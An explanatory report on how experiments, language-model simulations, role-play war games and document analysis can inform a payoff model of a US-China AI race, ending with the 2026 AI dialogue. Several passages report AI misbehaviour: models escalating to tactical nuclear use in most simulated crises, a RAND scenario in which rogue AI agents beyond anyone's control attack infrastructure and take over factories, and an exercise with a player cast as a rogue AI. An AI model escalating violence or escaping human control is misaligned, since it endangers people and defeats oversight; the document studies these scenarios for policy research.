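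The participants then said how likely they were to join an imaginary trade agreement. Half of them, chosen at random, read that it had an independent enforcement mechanism. Among students, enforcement raised the stated likelihood of joining by about 5 percentage points. Students who reasoned at least two steps ahead were about 11 points more likely to join, while patience made no clear difference. Elites and students did not differ significantly in these patterns, but a sample of 92 could easily miss a moderate difference.

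Officials with more foresight may not cooperate more over AI. The imaginary agreement became more valuable to each country as others joined, which makes it resemble a stag hunt. Some of the students with more foresight explained that their country's membership would encourage others to join. But in a prisoner's dilemma played once, thinking further ahead gives a player no reason to cooperate.

The elites also weren't a random sample. The researchers found them through professional contacts, and about a fifth of those invited took part. When the researchers sent the same invitation to congressional staff who didn't know their laboratory, nobody took part. The study included no Chinese officials, so applying its results to them is guesswork. Personal patience also may not carry over to government policy, because a negotiator who would wait a month for an extra $10 may work for a president who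 faces an election in a year.

### How similarly elites and the public respond

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run on both elites and ordinary people. He compared how much each experimental change, such as different wording or extra information, affected the two groups (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022, *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*). The effects differed significantly in 39 of 162 comparisons, and in only 19 after he corrected for the number of tests. This seems reassuring for anyone who relies on student experiments.

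Guntermann and Lenz reanalysed the data and confirmed the broad pattern, but found that only 28 of the experimental changes significantly affected the public and only 30 significantly affected elites. If a change affects neither group, the groups will look alike however differently they think. Among the changes that significantly affected elites, 63% had significantly different effects on the two groups. That figure probably exaggerates the difference, because selecting significant effects favours those that look large by chance. The evidence so far doesn't show whether officials and the public respond alike to things that matter to them.

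Two groups can respond equally to inspections and still behave very differently. Suppose inspections raise the share of students who choose restraint from 60% to 70%, and the share of officials from 30% to 40%. The effect is 10 percentage points in both groups. An analyst could use the student experiment to estimate how much inspections help, but using it to estimate how often officials choose restraint would give a figure 30 points too high.

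Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of elites and the American public in surveys from 1975 to 2018, and found that they were much more similar after he adjusted for demographic differences. His abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), attributes many of the gaps to "basic compositional differences" between the groups rather than to elites' expertise. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used seven pairs of surveys and found that foreign policy elites overestimated how isolationist Americans were. A president could therefore abandon an AI agreement in the mistaken belief that the public opposes it.

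### Groups and individuals

These studies tested people one at a time, but governments make decisions in cabinets and committees. In laboratory prisoner's dilemmas, groups usually cooperate less with each other than individuals do. Psychologists call this the discontinuity effect and attribute it partly to greed and fear. Members of a group can encourage each other to put the group's interests first, and they tend to expect other groups to be competitive.

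Greed and fear have different effects in the RAND example. If c exceeds g, a country has nothing to gain by accelerating against a rival that restrains, so greed is not enough to start a race, but fear still is. With c at 20, a committee would switch from restraint to acceleration if its discussions lowered its confidence that the rival would restrain from 70% to 50%. But a laboratory group is often a few students who have just met, while a government committee has expert advisers, written records and members who may have to defend the decision later. These differences could make the committee more careful or more suspicious.

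### People in an AI race

The July 2026 experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is much closer to AI. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

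The players also earned points in each round.

| Own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Each round is a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because unsafe development gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does, and both players get more if both develop unsafely than if both develop safely.

A risk that builds up over the rounds can make the whole race a dilemma. A winner who had always chosen unsafe lost everything with a probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. If the winner had chosen unsafe in only half the rounds, the risk was half as large. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always choose safe can each expect half the prize plus nine points, or 59 points. Two who always choose unsafe can each expect 68 points multiplied by one minus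 the risk. Above a risk of about 13%, both players would therefore be better off if both always chose safe.

The same arithmetic gives the payoffs when the players choose differently, provided that each sticks to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Safe alone | Both unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | Stag hunt |
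| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | Stag hunt |

A maximum risk between about 13% and 51% would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, but the researchers didn't test one.

If players can vary their choices between rounds, one unsafe choice in a nine-round race is enough to beat a rival who always chooses safe by half a step. With a maximum risk of 60%, the player who does this has about a 7% chance of losing everything and an expected payoff of about 103 instead of 59. Always choosing safe is therefore not an equilibrium. Among the four simple strategies that the researchers modelled, the equilibrium is mostly or entirely unsafe play when the maximum risk is 10% or 60%. When it is 90%, the equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival.

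The participants didn't follow this pattern. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gamble, would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

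The results about falling behind came from later, exploratory analysis. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Being behind had a weaker and less consistent association. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, each step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant, and was not significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. The evidence is therefore weaker than the study's title suggests, and the researchers warn against reading these associations as causes.

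The comparison with the 10% version is also weaker than it looks. The researchers added that version after seeing the first results, and about 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. After they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the versions were no longer significant.

A setback in this race hurt only the winner, whereas the harm c in the RAND example affects both countries. So the experiment can't show whether people would hold back to avoid a disaster that would also hurt their rival.

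### Language models in place of people

Researchers may want to use language models in place of officials because the models are cheap to run and can play thousands of games. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same race and compared their first five rounds with those of the 340 people. A computer program sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the people, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's into two.

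Some of this difference is unsurprising, since 60 games played by one model are more like one person playing 60 times than like 60 different people playing once. But an analyst who uses one model to simulate 60 officials has the same problem, and may mistake agreement among the simulated officials for a reliable forecast.

A language model can also match the human average even when its choices depend on different things. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time. When Pham and colleagues examined what predicted these choices, the rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. An analyst who used GPT-5.4-nano to predict how officials would respond to a rival's slowdown would probably underestimate the response.

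Telling a model to be very bold rather than very cautious raised its share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for risk had almost no relation to their choices. An analyst who asks a model to play a bold Chinese official may therefore get a race because of the word "bold". Pham and colleagues also tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Stronger models may well do better, and researchers can run the same test before trusting any model's play.

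*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 dilemmas, most of them versions of well-known two-by-two games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons without knowing what a rival will do. GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, wrote the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks. Two copies of the same model played each game, and the researchers recorded how often the pair reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. The average rate was 61% overall, 77% in chicken, 57% in the stag hunt and 47% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus reached that outcome 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%, so an analyst could get almost any forecast depending on which model they used.

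The format of the question also affected the models' choices. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made the models play the equilibrium more often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. Given only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, with no story, the models chose the equilibrium 91% of the time. If an analyst gives a model the RAND table and the model chooses to accelerate, the table may have prompted that answer. The result would be weak evidence of what a government would do, even though it would look like independent support for the equilibrium.

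These tests are still useful for finding ideas to test on people. Adding a trusted mediator to the scenarios raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points on average. In chicken, letting the players exchange messages first raised the share of games ending in a crash from 6% to 26%, because models that predicted the other would swerve often went straight. The results also matter directly if governments take advice from such models. But a model has no career, voters or country to lose, and its training data probably include many textbook solutions to these games.

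### Adjusting a model for real behaviour

The elite studies tested roughly the right people, but with tiny stakes and hypothetical treaties. The race experiment used a more relevant game, but its players were anonymous strangers who could earn a bonus of at most £5. Governments know each other's history, can talk before they act, and may put millions of lives at risk. Larger stakes might make officials calculate more carefully or make them more afraid of being left behind.

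An analyst should therefore trust the direction of an experimental result more than its size. Many experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma have also found that people respond to a rival's last move, so it is reasonable to expect governments to do the same to some extent. But the 56% rate of unsafe choices is not an estimate of how often China would accelerate.

The RAND example can still show how likely unexpected behaviour must be before a recommendation changes. Suppose Beijing intends to restrain, but anger, confusion or a domestic quarrel might lead it to accelerate anyway. When c is 20, Washington should still restrain if it thinks the chance of this is below 40%, but when c is 13, an 8% chance is enough to make restraint the worse choice.

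Threats of retaliation need a similar check. In the earlier example with c = 5, mutual restraint held because each country was certain to match its rival's acceleration in time. If the rival matches with probability m, cheating yields 77 − 12m on average, compared with 70 for restraint, so restraint holds only if m is above about 58%. Governments' responses to past breaches of arms control and trade agreements would be better evidence about m than the choices of strangers in an online race.

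## Running role-play exercises

In a role-play exercise, people play governments, firms or agencies through an unfolding scenario. They can try moves that nobody listed, and an umpire, also called a referee or facilitator, decides what happens as a result. Laboratory subjects, by contrast, choose from a list of moves that researchers have written.

Suppose a group plays out the RAND example with c = 20. The United States and China have agreed to restraint, and the player acting as US president is 70% confident that China will keep the agreement. The umpire announces that a cyberattack of unknown origin has shut down a large American data centre. The player acting as defence secretary blames China. The player running the company that owns the data centre suspects one of its own AI models, but keeps quiet for fear of losing government contracts. The president's confidence in China falls to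 50%, below the 60% that restraint requires, so the agreement ends even though China has kept it.

An analyst could easily lower q from 0.7 to 0.5 in the payoff table, but probably wouldn't think of the silent chief executive. People in an exercise may think of him because members of the same team have different aims, players make mistakes, and events change the stakes between turns.

### From RAND to MIT and the State Department

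*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reports that the political games RAND's social scientists played in 1955 and 1956 had little influence inside RAND but spread quickly outside it. A diplomat who played in the fourth round was so impressed that by 1958 the State Department was looking into using the method to train its staff. W. P. Davison took leave from RAND to teach at MIT, where his game interested Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist and former State Department official. Bloomfield then ran a game about a crisis that followed the fall of the Polish government, and later ran many more. The political scientist Reid Pauly later studied 26 games played between 1958 and 1972, and found that players used nuclear weapons in two of them. If the games were independent, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 25%.

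### What happens when people play out an AI race

The longest-running of the AI exercises is Intelligence Rising, in which players represent the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years, all before 2025. Players often reached international agreements, but these tended to be fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These are the impressions of people who designed or ran the games, so they are more useful for identifying things to look for than for estimating how often agreements fail.

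RAND has since run a much larger series on AGI crises, using its "Day After" format. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. An exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Usually, 10 to 16 players act as the American president's senior national security officials, with the facilitator as national security adviser. They hear a briefing on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, discuss options, and recommend what the president should do. In a second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise again. Nobody plays China, whose actions are scripted, so these exercises can show how Americans might respond to China but not how China might respond to them.

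In the Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already built AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

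In the RAND table's terms, the players were arguing about A − B and c. This modestly supports the table's choice of quantities, since nobody had given the players the table. However, RAND also wrote the scenario and built it around who gets there first. The players also raised options that the table lacks, such as relaxing energy regulations and giving AI companies access to classified data.

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water systems and power supplies that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players don't know who is responsible until a week later in the story, when they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now taking over factories. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that in all four runs the advice depended on whom the players suspected. If China had done it, they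 saw an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, which the United States could hardly combine with the first response.

A payoff table for this crisis would need to include the chance of blaming the wrong attacker. The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres the attackers might have entered and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Similarly, an analyst comparing policies across several possible games looks for policies that make sense in all of them.

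RAND's 2026 exercises have moved further from the two-country race. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France for *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Fifteen to 20 senior officials played a cabinet whose government had funded a national AI company. Criminals were using the company's model for cyberattacks, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and harming a strategic asset. The officials also had to rely on the company's account of the risks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which left the government with much less leverage.

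The restrain-or-accelerate table omits a government's embarrassment over its own investment. An analyst could account for it by lowering the payoff for restraint, though three exercises aren't enough to estimate by how much.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, runs an exercise in which people can play the AI itself. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, one player's account, describes a session with about a dozen people. The roles included a US president, a chief of staff, a single representative of everyone working on AI safety, and a rogue AI, played by the writer. The exercise starts at the April 2027 point in AI 2027, the project's 2025 scenario of how powerful AI might arrive. The scenario's writers think major governments would consider extreme moves after that point. Most runs end with superintelligence. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include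 an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. In some runs, the governments do little and the leading company ends up with the power.

The project also used about 25 exercises to help write AI 2027, so the scenario and the exercise are not independent evidence. A group that starts close to superintelligence, with rules written by people who expect it, will probably reach it. The variety of endings is more informative because it shows that players with the same starting point can still disagree about whether governments will take control.

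### Language models as national leaders

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which language models replaced the human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which could differ from the signal. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

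In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller type meant for the battlefield. Full strategic attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never backed down, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

By contrast, only two of the 26 games in Pauly's study went nuclear. The difference might not come from the players, though, because the two sets of games had different crises and rules. Payne's models began in a nuclear confrontation and chose from a menu that included nuclear strikes. Bloomfield's players faced many kinds of crisis and talked to one another for hours or days.

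The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no stated end but escalated sharply when it had a deadline. A forecaster could therefore make it look peaceful or reckless by changing one line of the instructions. Real leaders respond to deadlines too, but no evidence shows they respond as GPT-5.2 does. They also have advisers who can resign and officers who can question an order. Payne argues that such simulations are useful for studying strategy only if researchers check them against what they know about human reasoning.

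Language models may be more useful in an exercise as assistants than as leaders. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in a CIA journal, describes unclassified war games in which officers practise intelligence work with AI assistants. The organisers of an AI exercise could also have models play through their rules a few dozen times to find loopholes before running it with former cabinet members.

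### Designing an exercise

An organiser should start with a question that the players can help to answer, such as "What might make an American government abandon a slowdown after an unexplained accident?" The players can suggest causes, and the organiser can check later whether each one is plausible. "Will China race?" is a much worse question for a group of Americans, because they have no special knowledge of what China will do.

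The next task is to recruit players. For Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues first invited current and former officials whose offices dealt with AI, then people from other agencies that such a crisis might involve, and then people whom invitees and RAND's experts recommended. Even so, current and former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places across the four runs. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, while in another all were officials. The mix can matter, since Pauly found that elite players were more reluctant than others to use nuclear weapons. An exercise about a slowdown would benefit from someone who has enforced export controls, someone who has negotiated with Chinese officials, and someone who has managed a large training run.

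The rival's team is harder to fill. In RAND's fourth game, in 1956, an American diplomat and two RAND specialists played the part of the Soviet Union. If American specialists play Beijing, their moves show how they expect Beijing to act, and the organiser should report the moves as the specialists' expectations.

Each state needs several roles with conflicting aims. On the American team, the commerce secretary might lose influence if chip sales fall, the defence secretary might want the newest models for the military, and a company head might be able to continue a training run in secret. The Chinese team could include a regulator who fears losing control of AI and a provincial leader with half-built data centres to pay for. The organiser gives each player a private sheet with their aims and any information the others lack. If everyone on a team receives the same sheet, the team will behave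 much like the single player in a payoff table.

Players also need to know whether to do what they think is wise or what the real official would probably do. RAND's 1950s rules treated these as two different games, one for developing strategies and one for exploring the likely course of events. In the fourth round, only the American team could try any strategy it liked. This helped test American strategies but made the whole game a poor forecast.

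Before anyone plays, the organiser should write down what the umpire will decide and how. If inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a cheat, the umpire can roll a ten-sided die and announce a detection on 1 to 8. Some rulings need judgement, such as whether the public would panic after an accident. Two umpires can make these separately and compare their answers to see how much the story depends on one person's opinion. RAND's players could argue with the referee about whether a move was feasible. This is worth copying because a former official may know that an agency lacks a legal power the umpire has assumed it has.

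To learn what causes a result, the organiser has to hold the script constant and vary one condition. For example, investigators might identify the cause of the accident within a day in half of the runs and within a month in the other half. The organiser should assign groups to the two versions at random. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible for collecting ideas, but it makes the runs harder to compare. RAND's referees in the 1950s could also return to an earlier move and replay the game with a different one. A replay keeps the same people and history, although the players know how the first attempt ended.

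Finally, the organiser needs to record the players' reasons. RAND's referees could require a player to explain a move in writing and state its expected consequences. An organiser today could also ask for each player's estimate of q before every turn. Suppose two American teams both abandon a slowdown, one because it suspects China of cheating and the other because its companies won't comply. A list of moves wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Inspections in China might have saved the agreement in the first case, but they wouldn't have made the American companies comply in the second.

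### How exercises mislead

An organiser's beliefs can determine a result without anyone noticing. In Robot Insurgency, players stressed the importance of finding out who was behind the attack, but the designers had withheld that information and asked the players about it. The designers had also chosen to emphasise the loss of control over AI, so its appearance in every run doesn't show how likely it is. The finding that players wanted incompatible things from China is more useful, because it depended on their own judgement.

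An umpire has even more influence in a freer game. An umpire who believes that China would cheat on any agreement may keep introducing events in which it cheats, and the players will mistake this for evidence that agreements fail. The best check is to run the same script with an umpire who believes the opposite.

The small number of runs is a more ordinary problem. An outcome with a 50% chance will appear in all of four runs about one time in 16. Comparing conditions is harder still. Suppose the slowdown collapses in four of five runs when the cause of the accident stays unknown for a month, and in one of five when investigators find it within a day. If the delay had no effect and the five collapses fell at random among the ten runs, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about 21% of the time. With a dozen players per run, the organiser would have to fill 120 places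 and still couldn't be confident that faster investigations help.

Players may also be bold because their decisions have no real consequences. They can still take a game seriously, however. In a survey of 77 participants in the MIT games, cited in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, about 65% reported an "extreme" or "intense" degree of emotional involvement. But even a deeply involved player can misjudge what a real president would risk. Some players may even be too cautious, for instance if they are sitting next to a future employer.

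Formal models have similar faults. Abraham and colleagues built their own beliefs into the RAND table by making both countries bear c in full whenever either accelerates. A reader who disagrees can change the formula in minutes, whereas testing a different umpire's ruling would require reassembling the players. The table also gives the same answer for the same inputs, so its results don't depend on who happened to take part. But it avoids the problem of bold players only by assuming that everyone calculates correctly.

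Role-play exercises are better at revealing what the builder of a payoff table left out, such as a company head who hides the cause of an accident. They are poor at showing how much an omission matters, so an analyst can take the idea from an exercise and test its importance in the table.

Suppose several groups abandon a slowdown after an accident that each side blames on the other. In the RAND example with c = 20, suppose also that Washington is 70% confident that Beijing will restrain itself if there is no accident, and that Beijing will accelerate if there is one. If a is the chance of the accident, Washington's overall confidence is 0.7 × (1 − a), which stays above the required 60% only if a is below about 14%. The exercises can't show whether the real chance is 2% or 30%. To estimate it, the analyst would need records of how often AI systems cause serious incidents and how long investigators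 take to explain them.

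## Combining the model with qualitative analysis in US-China talks

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Such alerts might keep an unexplained accident from ending a slowdown in AI development, but the two governments had not agreed to slow down. An analyst needs the record of the talks as well as a payoff table to understand why they agreed to the alerts but not to a slowdown.

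### What the two governments proposed, agreed and left out

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). On 20 September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington, economic officials from both countries met in New York and discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026).

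In public, the presidents wanted different things from the Washington summit. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that was China's position too.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical sentences that the two governments published when the summit ended. The governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also extended a trade truce by two months and planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

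On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The presidents met there on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

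It is unclear whether officials held the November round as a separate meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention one. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a 24 November opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, still gave only the month for which the round was scheduled.

| Subject | Result by late November | Left open in public |
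|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | A channel for reporting them | Which incidents count, how fast to report them, who answers |
| Risks and benefits | A continuing dialogue | Who attends, and what they must settle |
| Testing before release | An expected exchange of methods | Any shared standard or duty to test |
| Military decisions | A commitment that Bessent described | A common text, and a way to check compliance |
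| Pace of AI development | Nothing announced | Whether either side would accept a limit |

### What the payoff table contributes

In the RAND example, both countries gain from a slowdown when the shared cost c is 20, but each needs to be more than 60% confident that the other will slow down too, so monitoring matters. When c is 5, no amount of confidence is enough. An American negotiator should therefore find out whether Chinese officials doubt that the danger is serious or doubt that the United States would keep to an agreement. Evidence about accidents might persuade them in the first case, and inspections might reassure them in the second.

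The table also helps an analyst ask which term an offer is meant to change. Inspections raise q, while chip controls affect x and the value of winning. The incident channel could affect either q or c, with quite different results.

In the earlier agreement, Washington is 70% confident that Beijing will comply if there is no accident. If the chance of an accident were 30% and every accident ended the agreement, Washington's overall confidence would be only 49%. With prompt warnings, the agreement might survive some accidents. If it survived more than about 52% of them, Washington's confidence would pass 60%.

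Suppose there is no agreement and both countries are racing. If early warnings limit the damage from accidents, c might fall from 20 to 15, and each country would get 55 from the race instead of 50. Governments that intend to keep racing would therefore want a channel for these warnings, so its creation is poor evidence that either is moving towards restraint. The channel could also make a later slowdown harder to arrange, because with c at 15 each country would need to be 80% confident that the other would slow down too.

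Agreeing to a channel is also easier than using it. Suppose each country has one serious accident. A warning saves the country that receives it 6 points, but the sender loses 2 points through embarrassment and revealed secrets. One country's payoffs are then as follows.

| Own choice | Rival warns | Rival hides its accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Warn** | 4 | −2 |
| **Hide the accident** | 6 | 0 |

Deciding whether to warn each other about accidents is a prisoner's dilemma for the two countries. Since they expect more accidents, they could keep warning each other, but only if each would eventually find out when the other had hidden one. The details of the warning channel therefore matter. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan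 Tantian, a Chinese state media account, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do about a side that fails to report.

### Reading the agreed text

The September commitments fit neither "restrain" nor "accelerate". A country could exchange views, answer the incident line and double the size of its next training run without breaking any of them. Researchers can use document analysis, comparing the exact wording, authors and dates of texts, to identify what the parties agreed to do before assigning payoffs.

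The two September texts differ in small ways that can mislead. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government an "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not only for systems far more capable than people. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on its term, yet the Chinese text still used "AI". An analyst who searched official statements for "superintelligence" could mistake a change of name for a decision to discuss the most dangerous systems.

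The military commitment needs more careful reading because Bessent described its scope in two ways in the same interview, first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions". Xinhua reported only a general call from Xi to keep AI under human control. The two governments had shown in September that they could publish matching sentences when they had agreed on the wording.

Suppose an analyst thinks the presidents were equally likely to have agreed on a specific rule or to have just exchanged similar views. If Xinhua would report a rule 70% of the time, and would make an exchange of views sound like a rule 10% of the time, its silence lowers the probability of a rule from 50% to 25%. China may have had its own reasons to leave the rule out, so the 70% could be too high. A joint text that defined "major" would be far better evidence than either country's account. Even then,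 a country could obey the rule while accelerating, because the rule concerns how armies use AI, not how fast companies improve it.

### Finding overlap that two choices hide

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used document analysis on a larger scale in *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They read more than 40 AI policy and corporate governance documents from the two countries in their original languages. They compared the risks discussed and the governance approaches favoured in the documents, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents.

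In the qualitative analysis, US and Chinese documents overlapped strongly or moderately in several areas. Documents from both countries raised concerns about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems. They also supported involving many kinds of organisations in governance and described a role for AI in improving safety.

A payoff table in which both countries accelerate would not show any of this. Two governments can refuse to slow down and still both want systems that work as intended, so their officials have something to discuss. The study came out before the 2026 talks, so those talks are a rough test of it. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods fits the finding on reliability. The incident channel fits less well, since governments can share a concern about accidents and still prefer to keep their own accidents secret.

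Documents record what governments and companies were willing to publish, which may differ from what they would make concessions to get. Officials can also use the same word for different aims. For example, one government might want transparency so that customers can challenge a decision, and another so that regulators can control what a system tells the public. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argued that the two sides in the dialogue must first agree on what a "major risk" is.

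Researchers could test this by giving American and Chinese officials the same 20 invented incidents and asking which ones they would report. Agreement on 18 would suggest that the two groups understand the shared vocabulary in the same way. If they agreed on only ten, which is what coin tosses would produce on average, the overlap in documents would be of little use to the people running the channel.

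### Tracing how AI reached the agenda

A payoff table can show that a deal would be worth having, but not why two presidents took up the subject when they did. Researchers can study the timing through process tracing, which means checking the evidence for each step between a supposed cause and its result. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) distinguishes tests by how much they prove. An explanation that fails a "hoop test" is seriously weakened, but passing doesn't confirm it. "Smoking-gun" evidence strongly supports an explanation, which may still be true if no such evidence is found.

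One plausible explanation is that frightened AI developers put AI on the summit agenda. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and the Hugging Face break-in both came in July, and Amodei called for a slowdown in September. On 14 September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the agenda to concern about catastrophic risks.

The explanation has to pass a hoop test by showing that the warnings came before the decision. The presidents had already decided in May to start talks, so the warnings can't explain that decision, but they may still explain why AI became more prominent by September. A smoking gun would be an August memo in which an official proposed the incident channel and cited the Hugging Face attack.

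Another explanation is that AI entered through the trade talks. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the reporter to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). Her answer suggests that the foreign ministry wasn't in charge, but not that anyone exchanged AI promises for lower tariffs. The trade talks may have been the only regular meetings available.

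With c at 5, a country gains 7 by accelerating alone instead of keeping to mutual restraint. If cheating also meant losing a trade deal worth more than 7, restraint could hold. An analyst should add that loss to the model only after finding evidence that someone linked the deal to AI restraint. Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November and the Shenzhen summit still went ahead three days later, which counts against a tight link. But Beijing may have objected in private, or wanted the tariff cuts too much to walk away.

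Comparing the 2026 dialogue with an earlier case can narrow the possibilities. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. AI experts had issued prominent warnings before that agreement too, so the comparison can't show whether such warnings are necessary, but it can help in studying how long talks last. Diplomats and national security officials ran the Geneva meeting, and no second round followed before Biden left office. The 2026 dialogue is instead part of the trade talks, which may be part of the reason if it lasts longer, but will have been a weakness if a tariff dispute interrupts it.

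### Asking what the leaders wanted

The leaders' own aims are even harder to establish from public texts. Trump approved an alert system while saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are consistent if he wanted protection from accidents without a slowdown, but also if he cared little about AI safety and wanted a friendly summit.

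Chow reports that former US officials also supported talks as a way to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A government that joined for this reason might keep attending for years without becoming any more willing to restrain itself.

Interviews can help separate these motives. An analyst could start with officials from the New York meeting and participants in the unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes those talks. It is better to ask interviewees when they first heard of the incident channel, which proposals others rejected, and who objected than to ask why they agreed, which invites a flattering answer. The analyst should interview the two sides separately and compare their answers with drafts or calendars.

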